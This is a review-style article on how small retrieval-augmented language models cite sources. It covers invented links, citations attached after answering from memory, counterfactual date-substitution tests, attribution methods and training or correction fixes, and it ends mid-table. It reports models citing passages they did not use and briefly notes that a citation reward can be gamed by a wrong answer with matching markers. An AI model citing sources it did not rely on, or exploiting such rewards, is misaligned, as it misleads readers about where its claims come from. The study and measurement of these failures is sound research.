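One wrong character can break a web address. Onweller and colleagues tested the links in research reports by 14 models that could search the web. More than 94% of the links worked for 12 of the models, but only 83.9% did for GPT-OSS-120B and 80.8% for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-OSS-120B produced a report with valid citations for only 40% of the queries, and Llama 4 Maverick for only 30%, so their link figures come from their more successful attempts. None of the 14 models is known to have 8 billion parameters or fewer.

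A link can be dead even if the model didn't invent it, because the owner may have removed the page or the site may have blocked the program that tested the link. Comparing the address with the search results would help to separate these links from invented ones. If the search returned that exact address, the model copied it correctly and the page was unavailable. If the search didn't return it, the model altered the address, recalled it from memory or made it up.

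Search results can also contain references that another model invented. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* describes how Google Scholar creates entries marked "[CITATION]" for works that it finds in bibliographies but cannot match to a document. An invented reference in a published paper can therefore get its own record, and a system that searches the web may treat it as genuine. Xu and colleagues found at least one invalid citation in 604 of 56,381 papers from leading conferences on AI and computer security, and the rate rose to 1.61% of papers in 2025.

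Even specialised search does not remove every error. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* cites error rates of 17% to 33% for commercial legal research tools that search a database of cases before answering. Magesh and colleagues (2025), who measured these rates, counted false answers and real cases that did not support the answer as well as invented cases, so the share of invented cases must be lower.

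### Why a numbered list makes invention easy to catch

Most of these problems disappear when the model receives a fixed list of numbered passages and cites only the numbers. A range check then catches every invented number and never rejects the number of a supplied passage. Unlike the audits of references from memory, this check needs no database or similarity threshold.

The same list helps keep the bibliographic details accurate. The model only has to write [2], and the software can print the title, authors and web address stored with passage 2. Those details will be as accurate as the stored record. If the model writes them itself, it can get them wrong even with the correct record in its prompt.

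None of the audits described here measures how often small models write passage numbers that are out of range, but it does happen. Langlais and colleagues found that training a model on a fixed number of sources led it to invent the missing ones when it received fewer.

Reference numbers already in the passages can make the count inaccurate. If a sentence in a passage from a research paper ends with "[14]", a model that copies the sentence may copy the number too. With five passages, the program would flag "[14]" as out of range, although the model did not invent it. A copied "[3]" would pass the test and seem to cite passage 3. Removing these numbers before the passages enter the prompt avoids both problems.

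The test also does not check whether a valid number is the right one. In the Kinshasa example, it rejects "28 March 2004 [2] [9]" but accepts "28 March 2004 [3] [4]". A model that chose numbers between 1 and 5 at random would pass every time.

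## Does a supported citation show that the model used the source?

A supported citation does not show that the model used the source, because a model can answer from memory and then cite a passage that happens to agree. Wallat and colleagues call such a citation correct because the source supports the statement, but not faithful because the source had no causal effect on what the model wrote.

Wallat and colleagues regard citations that a separate step adds to a finished answer as unfaithful by design, because that step has no information about how the model reached the answer. Citations that the model writes itself may or may not be faithful, and researchers test them by changing the passages. If a citation is faithful, changing the relevant fact in the source should change the answer or the evidence behind it, and adding irrelevant text to another passage should not move the citation.

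### Planting a phrase in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested how irrelevant text affects Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite. The model answered questions from Natural Questions using five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked again. The phrase alone doesn't support any claim, so if the model now cites the altered passage for that phrase, it is probably matching words.

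The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it came from a random document. The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. These rates cover only answers in which the phrase appeared again.

The experiment had no control measuring how often the model would have cited those passages without the planted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added this control when they repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B. For a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, the control rate is zero, because removing the phrase restores the original prompt and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. For a passage already cited elsewhere in the answer, the control rate is 100% if any citation in the answer counts. The raw rates for altered passages of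 that kind were high, at 79% to 90%, but below the control rate.

When the researchers added words to a passage the model had not cited, the model switched its citation to that passage in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three datasets based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on one based on web pages. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

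Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that such cases can be read another way, because the prompt told the model to use only the numbered passages and, after the change, some of the claim's words really were in the cartoon passage. They also always put the phrase at the end of a passage, where its position may have attracted the citation. Even a clear failure shows only that the model chose the marker badly, since it may have taken the answer from the right passage and then written the wrong number.

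### Changing a date in every passage

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge test more directly where the answer comes from. They change a fact in the passages and check whether the answer changes too, a method they call counterfactual value substitution. With the Kinshasa question, it would work like this:

1. The model answers "28 March 2004 [2] [4]".
2. A program looks for a number that appears in both the answer and the passages, here 2004. If the number is also in the question, the program discards the example.
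3. The program replaces 2004 with a false year, such as 1979, in every passage and every title.
4. The model answers the same question again.
5. If the new answer gives 1979, the model used the passages. If it still gives 2004, the model used its memory, because that year is no longer anywhere in the prompt. If it gives neither, the case is undecided.

In one case, Qwen2.5-7B followed an altered passage and gave the release date of the first iPhone as 29 June 1967. In another, it dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1037, with two citations, although the passages gave the year as 1866.

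The researchers asked each of six models 800 ASQA questions, with five passages per question and two worked examples. They left out the chat template because the models mostly ignored the citation format when prompted with it. The last two columns of the table show the share of claims with a marker.

| Model | Claims from memory | 95% interval | Marked, from memory | Marked, from passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
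| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% | 1 of 6 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% | 12 of 27 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% | 36 of 38 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% | 35 of 35 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% | 50 of 56 | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% | 66 of 70 | 98% |

The smallest models rarely answer from memory, but they also rarely cite. Qwen2.5-0.5B took nearly all its claims from the passages but added citation markers to only about one in eight of them. Qwen2.5-7B marked almost every claim, and about one in twelve of its marked claims came from memory. From 3 billion parameters upwards, models mark claims from memory and claims from the passages at similar rates, so a marker is almost no evidence of where a claim came from.

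Larger models probably answer from memory more often because they have memorized more. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the date for 220 of 425 claims. When given the altered passage, it answered from memory in 13.2% of those cases and in 2.9% of the others, so it usually followed the passage even when it could produce the date without it. The trend with size depends mostly on the smallest and largest models, since the 3B and 7B results are nearly the same.

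The intervals for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B do not overlap. Model family therefore matters about as much as model size, although two families are too few to show what causes the difference between them.

### How much depends on the false date

The rates change considerably with the distance between the true year and the false one:

| Distance | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
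| 18–40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model can reasonably reject a passage that dates the iPhone to 1967. The test then counts its answer as coming from memory, even though the model might have used the passage if the date had been right. The researchers describe the result as a measure of resistance to contradicting evidence. The smallest change, three years, is the fairest test of where an answer comes from because the altered date rarely looks absurd. It gives the best estimates, about 5% for the 7B model and 9% for the 14B model. The researchers tested Llama only with the default date change.

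In a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's records, the answer included both the false date and the date from the model's memory, along with an objection that the source seemed wrong. These answers count as based on the passages because they report the false date. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

The prompt also affects how often a model answers from memory. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 5.4% of cases with no worked examples and in 12.6% with four. The number of passages made no clear difference.

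### A mistake that doubled the first estimates

At first, the researchers changed the dates in the passages but not in their titles. A model could therefore read about an event in "2029" under the title "2016 Summer Olympics", answer "2016" from the title, and be counted as using its memory. Human checkers revealed the error when they labeled a sample of cases without seeing the program's labels. They disagreed with the program on 18 of 97 cases, 15 of them because of the unchanged titles.

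Correcting the titles and discarding questions that contained the date lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. Before the correction, the results for five combinations of model and dataset were all between 12% and 22%, which the researchers had taken for a stable finding. Other studies that replace facts in passages may have the same problem if they miss any occurrence of the original fact.

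After the correction, three people labelled 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B. Their majority verdict matched the program's on 83% of the cases with a label (kappa 0.66). In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the program attributed the answer to the passages while the people attributed it to memory, mostly because the model had reported the false date but objected to it. People did not check the labels for the smaller models.

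The test also covers only answers that share a number with the passages. About 70% of the ASQA answers did, but only 17% of those on ELI5 and 22% on QAMPARI. ELI5 produced four memory-based claims and QAMPARI three, too few to tell whether the problem is rarer in explanations and lists. Nobody knows whether the results for dates also hold for names or causal claims.

### Can training for better answers make this worse?

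A similar test with a wider range of facts suggests that a model can become more accurate and less responsive to its sources at the same time. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) edited one fact in each of a set of research papers so that the paper supported a different answer. The fact could be a name, a number, a comparison or the answer to a yes-or-no question. The researchers tested Qwen3-4B before and after on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes its own answers and a larger one guides its choice of each token.

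| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original paper | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| Correct on the edited paper | 44.5% | 39.2% |
| Kept the old answer after the edit | 20.1% | 35.8% |

The last row covers only questions that the model had answered correctly on the original paper. Some of the retained answers may be guesses, since a model that guesses "yes" can do so again after the edit. But the increase was largest, at about 20 points, on questions where the untrained model already favoured the original answer without seeing the paper, which suggests that the model was answering from memory. When Xu and colleagues instead trained the model on pairs of papers that supported different answers to the same question, it kept the old answer 25.9% of the time and lost only half a point of accuracy on the original papers.

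Khan and Bhuyan found no improvement from another kind of training, which rewards models for correct answers. They tested three search models that other developers had trained this way from Qwen2.5-7B. On most datasets, these models followed planted phrases about as often as the original did, and one was slightly worse. The study could have missed changes of less than about 7 points.

### Why checking for support does not help

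Abbas, Zia and Windridge also tested whether a program could find the memory-based claims without altering the passages and asking the model again. They scored each method by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen memory-based claim a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen passage-based one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

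An entailment model used to flag poorly supported claims as suspicious averaged 0.51 across the six models. Three other entailment models did little better. The researchers attribute this to post-rationalised citations agreeing with the answer and so passing the check.

That argument is sound for ordinary use, but it cannot explain this experiment's result, because the researchers had removed the true date from the passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 memory-based claims cited a passage containing their date, compared with 96.5% of the passage-based claims that had a citation. A program that only searched the cited passage for the claim's date would have had an AUROC of about 0.98.

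The entailment models failed to detect an obvious contradiction. The one in the main test even gave memory-based claims a higher average support score (0.33 against 0.21). The experiment is therefore better evidence that these models fail to detect changed numbers than that support checks cannot detect post-rationalisation. Searching the passage for the date would not help in practice either, because an unaltered passage normally contains the correct date.

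### Comparing probabilities with and without the passages

The best methods in the comparison measured how much the passages changed the model's expectations at the exact point where the date appears. One version is

change = log p(date | question, passages) − log p(date | question)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the date. Suppose the passages raise this probability from 0.80 to 0.95. The change is only 0.17, which suggests that the model already knew the date. If they raise it from 0.02 to 0.95, the change is 3.86, and the model probably needed the passages.

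The researchers' preferred version uses entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and had an average AUROC of 0.79. Making the comparison over a whole sentence lowered this to about 0.70 or less, because most of the other words carry no information about where the date came from. Probabilities measured only with the passages present were no better than chance for five of the six models, because once the date is in the prompt, a model gives it a high probability whether or not it learned the date in training.

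The method needs only two passes through the model and no new answer, so it can run on a laptop. But the 0.79 result assumes that the program is given the number to examine. When it examined every number in an answer from Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

A more basic problem is that the method detects what a model knows rather than what it used. A reader would most want to know whether the model used the passages when it could have made the claim without them, but for such claims from Qwen2.5-7B, the method's AUROC was only 0.65.

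### Why flagging suspicious claims did not pay

Even a fairly good detector gives many false alarms when few claims come from memory. Suppose a detector catches half of the claims that come from memory and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 8% of claims come from memory, then out of 1,000 claims it correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 92, so its precision is 0.30. If 20% come from memory, it correctly flags 100 and wrongly flags 80, so its precision is 0.56.

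To decide whether flagging is worthwhile, let c be the cost of missing a memory-based claim, relative to a cost of 1 for wrongly flagging a sound one. If the program flags a share b of all claims with a given precision, then

gain = b × (precision × c − (1 − precision)) = b × (precision × (1 + c) − 1)

The gain is positive only if

precision > 1 / (1 + c)

If the two kinds of error are equally bad, changing the labels of flagged claims helps only when the detector's precision is above 0.5. Its highest precision on any model was 0.45. At that precision, changing the labels of 100 flagged claims would correct 45 and make 55 wrong.

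A missed claim may well be worse than a false alarm, which only sends the reader to check a good citation. If it is three times as bad, the required precision drops to 0.25. With that weighting, flagging would have reduced the total harm from errors by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, by 3% for Llama and not at all for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Tracing an answer by removing passages

Another way to look for the source of an answer is to remove a passage and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. This is called leave-one-out attribution. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a cheaper method that removes random combinations. For an answer based on five passages, it calculates the probability p of the original answer for each combination and fits the equation

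log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₅v₅

where vᵢ is 1 if passage i is present and 0 if it is not. The weight wᵢ is the passage's score. The fitting method, called Lasso, pushes most weights to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sources.

In the Kinshasa example, suppose that removing [4] lowers the probability of "28 March 2004" from 0.9 to 0.1. Passage [4] then has a weight of about 4.4. If the model partly memorized the date in training and the probability drops only to 0.8, the weight is about 0.8. Passage [2] may get a weight near zero because the model can produce the fact that Kinshasa is the capital without it. A list of the passages that influenced the model can therefore leave out one that the reader needs.

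Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 random combinations of sentences, its scores predicted the effect of removing sentences at least as well as the alternatives. Ranking sentences by the model's attention worked nearly as well for Llama but poorly for Phi, so attention weights are an unreliable guide to what a small model used. ContextCite can also reveal a passage that the model misread, which a search for supporting text would miss.

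Removing a passage and measuring how much the answer changes does not reliably show whether the model used the passage or its memory. In *Cited but Unused*, leave-one-out scores had an average AUROC of 0.61 (0.5 is chance), and ContextCite scored 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B. If two passages contain the same date, removing one hardly affects the answer, even if the model took the date from that passage. A low score can mean that the model answered from memory, that another passage repeated the answer, or that the passage was irrelevant.

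Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied this ambiguity by training models on some of the text they later received as passages. They then compared how four tracing methods, including ContextCite, ranked the passages before and after training. For Llama 3 8B, agreement was between 0.36 and 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. Trinh and colleagues count this as a fault, since the passage supports the answer just as well after training. But a lower score for the passage may be right for someone who wants to know what caused the answer, because the model now depends less on the passage.

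The computation required is another obstacle on small hardware. ContextCite needs 32 to 256 passes through the model for each claim, and leave-one-out needs one for every part removed. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ways to reduce the work, including using a smaller model as a stand-in, but the smaller the stand-in, the less its scores match those of the original. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026), Liaw, Mehta and colleagues prove that the number of passes can depend on the accuracy required and not on the length of the prompt, if the model responds smoothly as parts of the prompt fade out. They tried this on Llama-3.2-1B. A low score is still ambiguous even when it can be calculated faster.

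### Asking the model where its answer came from

A user could ask the model whether it used the document or its own knowledge. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) examined what determines the reply in four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models read a one-sentence document and then answered a simple question, such as what the capital of France is.

Changing the document after the answer never changed the reply, so the models were not just rereading it. The researchers then took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the stored results of processing the question and answer from one run into the other. The reply always matched the run the results came from. The models therefore keep some trace of how they processed the question, and the reply depends on it.

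The trace may show only that a supporting document was available. When the document contained the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", the models answered that they had used the document, although they could surely have given this fact without it. Afendulev and colleagues do not claim that such answers are accurate in general, and they analysed only runs in which the model had first given the expected reply. A citation marker may be a less reliable sign that the model used a source than its answer to a direct question, since van Dort and Heuss suggest that citing can run in parallel to answering in Llama-3.1-8B.

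### When does the difference matter to a reader?

A supporting source is enough for someone who wants to confirm a fact. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) lists question answering and fact-checking as tasks of this kind. A faithful citation is not necessarily safer, because an answer can be faithful to its source and still be wrong, like the one that dated the iPhone to 1967.

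Whether the model used the source matters more when the documents may contradict what it learned in training. If a hospital revises a recommended dose, a model that answers from memory may give the old dose and cite the new guideline. A careful reader who opens the guideline will notice the error, but an entailment model may miss it. The hospital could test for this by changing some doses in test copies of its guidelines, by plausible amounts, and checking whether the answers change. Tests on documents that agree with the model's memory would not reveal the risk.

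The distinction between a passage and the model's memory also matters when one sentence draws on both. In *CiteEval*, Xu and colleagues discuss a sentence that describes two network devices. A passage supports the description of the hub, but the model describes the switch from memory. A single citation marker at the end may lead readers to trust both descriptions. Xu and colleagues' annotators can give facts from memory the citation number 0. A similar label would help readers, but a system would first need a reliable way to identify those facts.

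Some uses require knowing where the text actually came from. Worledge and colleagues mention paying authors whose work contributed to an output and finding the training examples behind a model's errors. They also argue that lawyers who draft documents with a model need both sources that show the claims are right and sources that show where the wording came from.

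## What makes a small model cite more reliably?

Researchers have mostly tried to fix citations that are missing, incomplete or wrong. They have done much less about cases where a model answers from memory and cites a source that happens to agree. The largest measured gains come from having a search program or a separate checker make some of the citation choices instead of the small model. Training has raised citation scores in some experiments and lowered them in others.

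### Training a small model to quote its sources

Langlais and colleagues trained two models, Pleias-RAG-350M and Pleias-RAG-1B, to support their statements with quotations. The models put each quotation and its source number inside a reference tag, like the ones Wikipedia editors use for footnotes. They write the quotations token by token, so they can keep only the relevant words, whereas software that inserts stored text may give the reader a whole paragraph to check. The drawbacks are that the models have to write more and can misquote.

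The training data consists of 3,126,691 artificial examples, about 9.5 billion tokens in all. Langlais and colleagues made them as follows:

1. They picked an excerpt at random from openly licensed text, and a version of Google's Gemma 3 12B wrote a question that the excerpt could answer.
2. The search program BM25 looked for other excerpts that matched the question.
3. They varied the number of sources from one to ten, because early models trained on a fixed number could invent the missing ones. In half of the examples they also shuffled the sources.
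4. In about 5% of the examples they swapped the question for an unrelated one, so that the right response was to decline.
5. Another version of Gemma 12B wrote the reasoning and the cited answer. It had learned from 4,000 examples that the researchers had cleared of invented citations.

The training ran on 16 H100 graphics cards, which is modest for a laboratory but far more than most people who want a model for their laptop have access to.

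The main benchmarks do not measure citation quality. On HotpotQA, MuSiQue and a similar dataset, a Gemma model compared only the final answers with the reference answers, and the October 2026 version of the paper still has no citation scores. The answers are good for such small models. The 350-million-parameter model at least partly solved 407 of the 864 questions that both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B got wrong.

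The paper prints two example outputs for questions that those larger models failed, and both contain citation errors. One question asks for the 2011 population of the village at the other end of the A5117 road from Shotwick. The model correctly answers 4,972, but also states that the village had 5,117 inhabitants, apparently because it mistook the road's number for a population. After this false claim, it quotes the source as "The A5117 runs between Shotwick and Helsby", but the original sentence begins with "It runs".

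The other question, in Italian, is who first recorded the song "Act Naturally". The source names Buck Owens, but the model answers Lennon–McCartney. It then states that Lennon and McCartney wrote the song, and cites an accurate quotation that names two other writers. If the automatic grader accepted this answer, the answer scores may also be too high. Two examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a real quotation can contradict the claim beside it. A reader can see the contradiction without opening the source.

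### Does fine-tuning raise citation scores?

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower task. In an early experiment, Penzkofer and Baumann fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models in two stages. The models first imitated 3,201 cited answers by GPT-3.5. They then wrote their own answers and received a reward for good citations:

reward = (precision + recall) / 2

In the Kinshasa example, citing [4] alone earns (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75, citing [2] and [4] earns 1, and citing [3] and [4] earns 0.5. When [4] is clearly right but a second passage is uncertain, adding the second passage therefore raises the expected reward only if that passage is more likely right than wrong. The reward doesn't depend on the answer, so "1960 [2] [4]" also earns 1. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model gives some protection against such exploits.

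| Model | Training | Precision | Recall | F1 | Words per answer | Documents cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 78 | 1.9 |
| | Imitation | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 19 | 1.3 |
| | Reward | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 142 | 2.9 |
| | Both | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 18 | 1.1 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 46 | 2.2 |
| | Imitation | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 21 | 1.2 |
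| | Reward | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 41 | 1.7 |
| | Both | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 16 | 1.0 |

Imitation alone made the answers shorter and lowered recall. After both stages, the models cited about one document per answer. That suits the test set, Natural Questions, where one document is usually enough, but one document would not be enough for the Kinshasa question. Nobody scored the answers, so the table can't show whether they got worse.

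Kelber and colleagues report smaller gains on a harder task, answering questions that require several research papers. They fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.2-3B on scientific answers with citations. Citation F1 rose from 17.7 to between 20.4 and 23.9 in four runs, close to the 24.9 that Llama-3.1-8B scored without fine-tuning. Five passes through the training data gave the same score as one. The test had only 108 questions, so some of the variation between runs is probably due to chance.

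They also tried LoRA, which needs less computing power because it trains only a small set of added parameters. Those runs scored between 19.4 and 24.5, but the paper is inconsistent about which model they used. The text refers to the 3-billion-parameter model, which would mean LoRA improved the score, but a table caption names the 8-billion-parameter model, which would mean every run scored slightly worse than with no training. The LoRA models also wrote much longer answers and sometimes repeated themselves.

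Fine-tuning may reduce a model's general knowledge. On medical questions without documents, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 64.4% to 60.6% after full fine-tuning. This loss matters less for a system that always supplies documents, and the model's accuracy with retrieved documents rose from 49.1% to 58.0%.

*VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result for APO, an existing training method that rewards good citations sentence by sentence. All five models tested had lower average citation F1 with APO than with a plain prompt and two worked examples. Llama-3-8B fell from 44.4 to 37.2, doing slightly better on multi-step questions but much worse on long answers. The researchers were comparing APO with their own method, so they had an interest in it scoring poorly, but the result still suggests that training for one kind of answer may not carry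 over to another.

### Showing the model more of each source

A designer can also change what the model reads. Many systems shorten sources to fit more of them into the prompt, which can remove the sentence that supports a claim. Chaganti tested this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on a laptop with 24 GB of memory.

Each of the 63 tasks came from a recent research paper. The model received the paper's title and abstract as a question and had to write a brief with citations. The right sources were the papers that the original paper cited, about 18 on average. In one condition the model used papers found by searching a collection of 1,062 documents, and in the other it received the right papers directly. Chaganti varied how many characters of each source the model saw. "Supported" is the share of cited claims that follow from their source, and "coverage" is short for trustworthy coverage, which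 is that share multiplied by citation recall.

| Characters per source | Supported, search results | Coverage, search results | Supported, right papers | Coverage, right papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 800 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| 1,200 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| 1,500 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

Support rose by 0.135 with search results (95% interval 0.08 to 0.19), and most of the gain came from the first 400 extra characters. Scores from a second automatic judge rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.61. The two judges agreed on only 75% of the claims, so the rise is more certain than the exact level of support.

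Coverage hardly changed after 800 characters because the search found only 43% of the right papers, and the model already cited more than 90% of those. Even if the model had cited all of them and supported every claim, coverage could not have exceeded 0.43, so the next improvement for this system would have to come from the search.

Longer excerpts didn't reduce omissions either. With search results, 51% of sentences had no citation when excerpts were 400 characters long, and 54% had none when they were 1,500. Some of these sentences may not have needed a citation, but a reader would still have to work out which.

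With the extra text, briefs became about 16% longer, but each task still took around 45 seconds. The model's input limit restricts how much text a designer can add. At roughly four characters per token, 15 sources of 1,500 characters take up about 5,600 of the 8,192 tokens available, and the brief itself may need 2,000.

Chaganti always showed the beginning of a source, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the amount of text from that of its position. The first 400 characters are mostly title and abstract, and longer excerpts may help because they include text beyond those. A system that picks the most relevant 400 characters might do as well as one that shows the first 1,500.

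### Forcing a valid number or an exact quotation

Constrained decoding guarantees that every cited passage exists and that every quotation is exact, but not that the passage supports the claim or that the citations are complete.

Enforcing the format can even hide a problem. Yeginbergen and colleagues require a citation after every claim, so a model that writes something from memory must still attach a quotation to it. The model then gives a wrong citation instead of omitting one, which is harder to spot.

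Strict copying has another cost. If the model fails to complete the format after its retries, the system discards the output and the user gets no answer. Yeginbergen and colleagues noticed that many failed quotations differed from the source by only a few words, so they also tried a more lenient method. The model writes freely, and a program then looks in the cited document for the most similar stretch of text. It accepts a match if

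overlap = shared words / all distinct words in either text ≥ 0.7

The misquotation about the A5117 would narrowly pass. It shares five words with the original, "runs between Shotwick and Helsby", and the two texts together contain seven distinct words, so the overlap is 5/7 = 0.71. The program would replace the misquotation with the real wording but leave the false population figure before it.

These are the F1 scores for quoting the right text:

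| Dataset | Qwen3-8B, instructions only | Qwen3-8B, exact copying | Qwen3-8B, matched afterwards | Gemma-3-12B, instructions only | Gemma-3-12B, exact copying | Gemma-3-12B, matched afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 12.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 | 12.4 | 30.0 | 41.8 |
| BioASQ | 6.2 | 17.4 | 24.2 | 28.8 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| ExpertQA | 5.6 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 16.0 | 27.3 | 30.1 |

Matching quotations to the document after generation did at least as well as exact copying in every case, and it doesn't need control over how the model generates text. But scores on BioASQ and ExpertQA stayed low with both methods. Once every quotation is real, the remaining errors come from quoting the wrong part of the document. For Qwen3-8B, the quotations also became less similar in meaning to the claims they followed, which suggests that some were irrelevant.

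### Letting a search program help choose

A search program is often better than a small model at finding the supporting passage. Buchmann and Gurevych use this in a method called Citention, which gives each passage a weighted sum of several scores:

score = w₁ × own citation + w₂ × attention + w₃ × search + b

The own-citation score is the probability the model gave the marker when writing it, averaged over the marker's tokens, or 0 if the model didn't cite the passage. The attention score is how much weight the model's attention heads gave the passage while processing the answer. The search score comes from a program that compares the passage with the question and the answer. The full version works the same way but uses three kinds of attention score and two search programs. The weights w and the constant b come from a linear model fitted to training questions, separately for each language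 model and dataset.

Suppose that the weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and that the model answers the Kinshasa question with "28 March 2004 [4]". The scores might look like this, leaving out b because it is the same for every passage:

| Passage | Own citation | Attention | Search | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [4], the coup | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.78 |
| [2], the capital | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
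| [3], irrelevant | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.14 |

Passage [2] has the second-highest score, although the model did not cite it, because the search program links it to the question. Software that cites the two highest-scoring passages would include it and complete the evidence.

The gains were largest for the weakest model. The table gives filtered recall averaged over the four CiteControl datasets:

| Model | Own citations | Neural search alone | Own citations and search | All signals |
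|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.2 | 85.1 | 84.1 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.1 | 86.2 | 88.3 | 87.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.7 | 85.0 | 90.8 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.8 | 85.9 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

For Llama-3.2-1B, almost all of the gain comes from the search program, so a designer could ignore the model's own markers. Only Qwen3-8B's citations were better than the search program's. For both Qwen models, combining attention with the other signals slightly lowered the average.

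These figures overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the software was given the number of passages each question needed. It always cited one more than that number, while the models had to choose how many to cite. Models usually cite too few passages on MuSiQue, so this probably explains part of the rise there, from 54.3 to 80.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. The extra citation also lowers precision. On a question that needs one passage, the software cites two, so at least half of its citations are unnecessary. A real product would have to estimate the number of passages needed or set a minimum score for citing one.

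A test on longer documents reduces this advantage, because the software always cited two passages per statement. Combining all the signals raised the share of supported statements for Llama-3.1-8B from 46.3% to 65.1% on questions about research papers and from 59.0% to 84.6% on summaries of government reports. For Llama-3.2-1B, both shares rose from under 10% to about 45%. Attention was more useful than search in this test, perhaps because longer answers provide more attention data.

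Using attention scores requires access to the model's internal calculations. It usually also requires another pass through the model, because the fast software that runs most models doesn't store the scores. The version that uses only the model's own citations and search avoids that pass and performs only slightly worse on CiteControl.

The simplest comparison method that Yeginbergen and colleagues tested let Gemma-3-12B answer freely and then searched the supplied documents for matching sentences. It chose the right documents more accurately than any of their other methods, with an F1 of 93.7 on ASQA and 82.5 on ExpertQA. But they had already removed the unsuitable documents from these datasets, so there were few wrong ones left to pick.

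### Replacing wrong markers

*CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) uses search to correct citation markers that the model has already written. The program splits the answer at the markers and replaces each claim's citations with citations to the same number of best-matching passages. The best simple version scores each passage by the words it shares with the claim (weight 0.8) and how well it matches the question (weight 0.2).

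This could turn "28 March 2004 [3] [4]" into "28 March 2004 [2] [4]", and it would replace an invented [9] with a citation to a real passage. It can't repair "28 March 2004 [4]" or help a statement with no citation, because it replaces citations without adding any.

Correction could help a lot if most errors come from citing the wrong retrieved passage. For one commercial model, about 80% of the facts that readers could not verify in the cited source were in another retrieved passage. Correction raised that model's overall accuracy by 15.5% in relative terms and took about 15 milliseconds per claim. Asking a large model to choose the passage took about 1.6 seconds and raised accuracy by only 1.9%.

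People checked these results by hand, but on only 50 questions. If the original system passed 35 of them, a gain of 15.5% would be about five more. Another commercial model did not improve. The study also provides little evidence about small models, because the only one it included, a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, cited so inconsistently that Maheshwari and colleagues left it out of the detailed checks.

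### Checking statements before the reader sees them

VeriCite adds a checker that can reject a statement. It works in three stages:

1. The model writes a cited answer. The entailment model TRUE checks each statement against the passages it cites, and the program deletes the statements that fail.
2. The model looks at each passage separately, decides whether it is useful and, if so, answers the question from that passage alone. TRUE checks these statements too, and the program adds the passage number to those that pass.
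3. The model combines the surviving statements into a final answer and keeps their markers.

In the last stage, the model only has to copy markers that are already there. These are averages over four datasets:

| Model | Citation F1, plain prompt | Citation F1, VeriCite | Correctness, plain prompt | Correctness, VeriCite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
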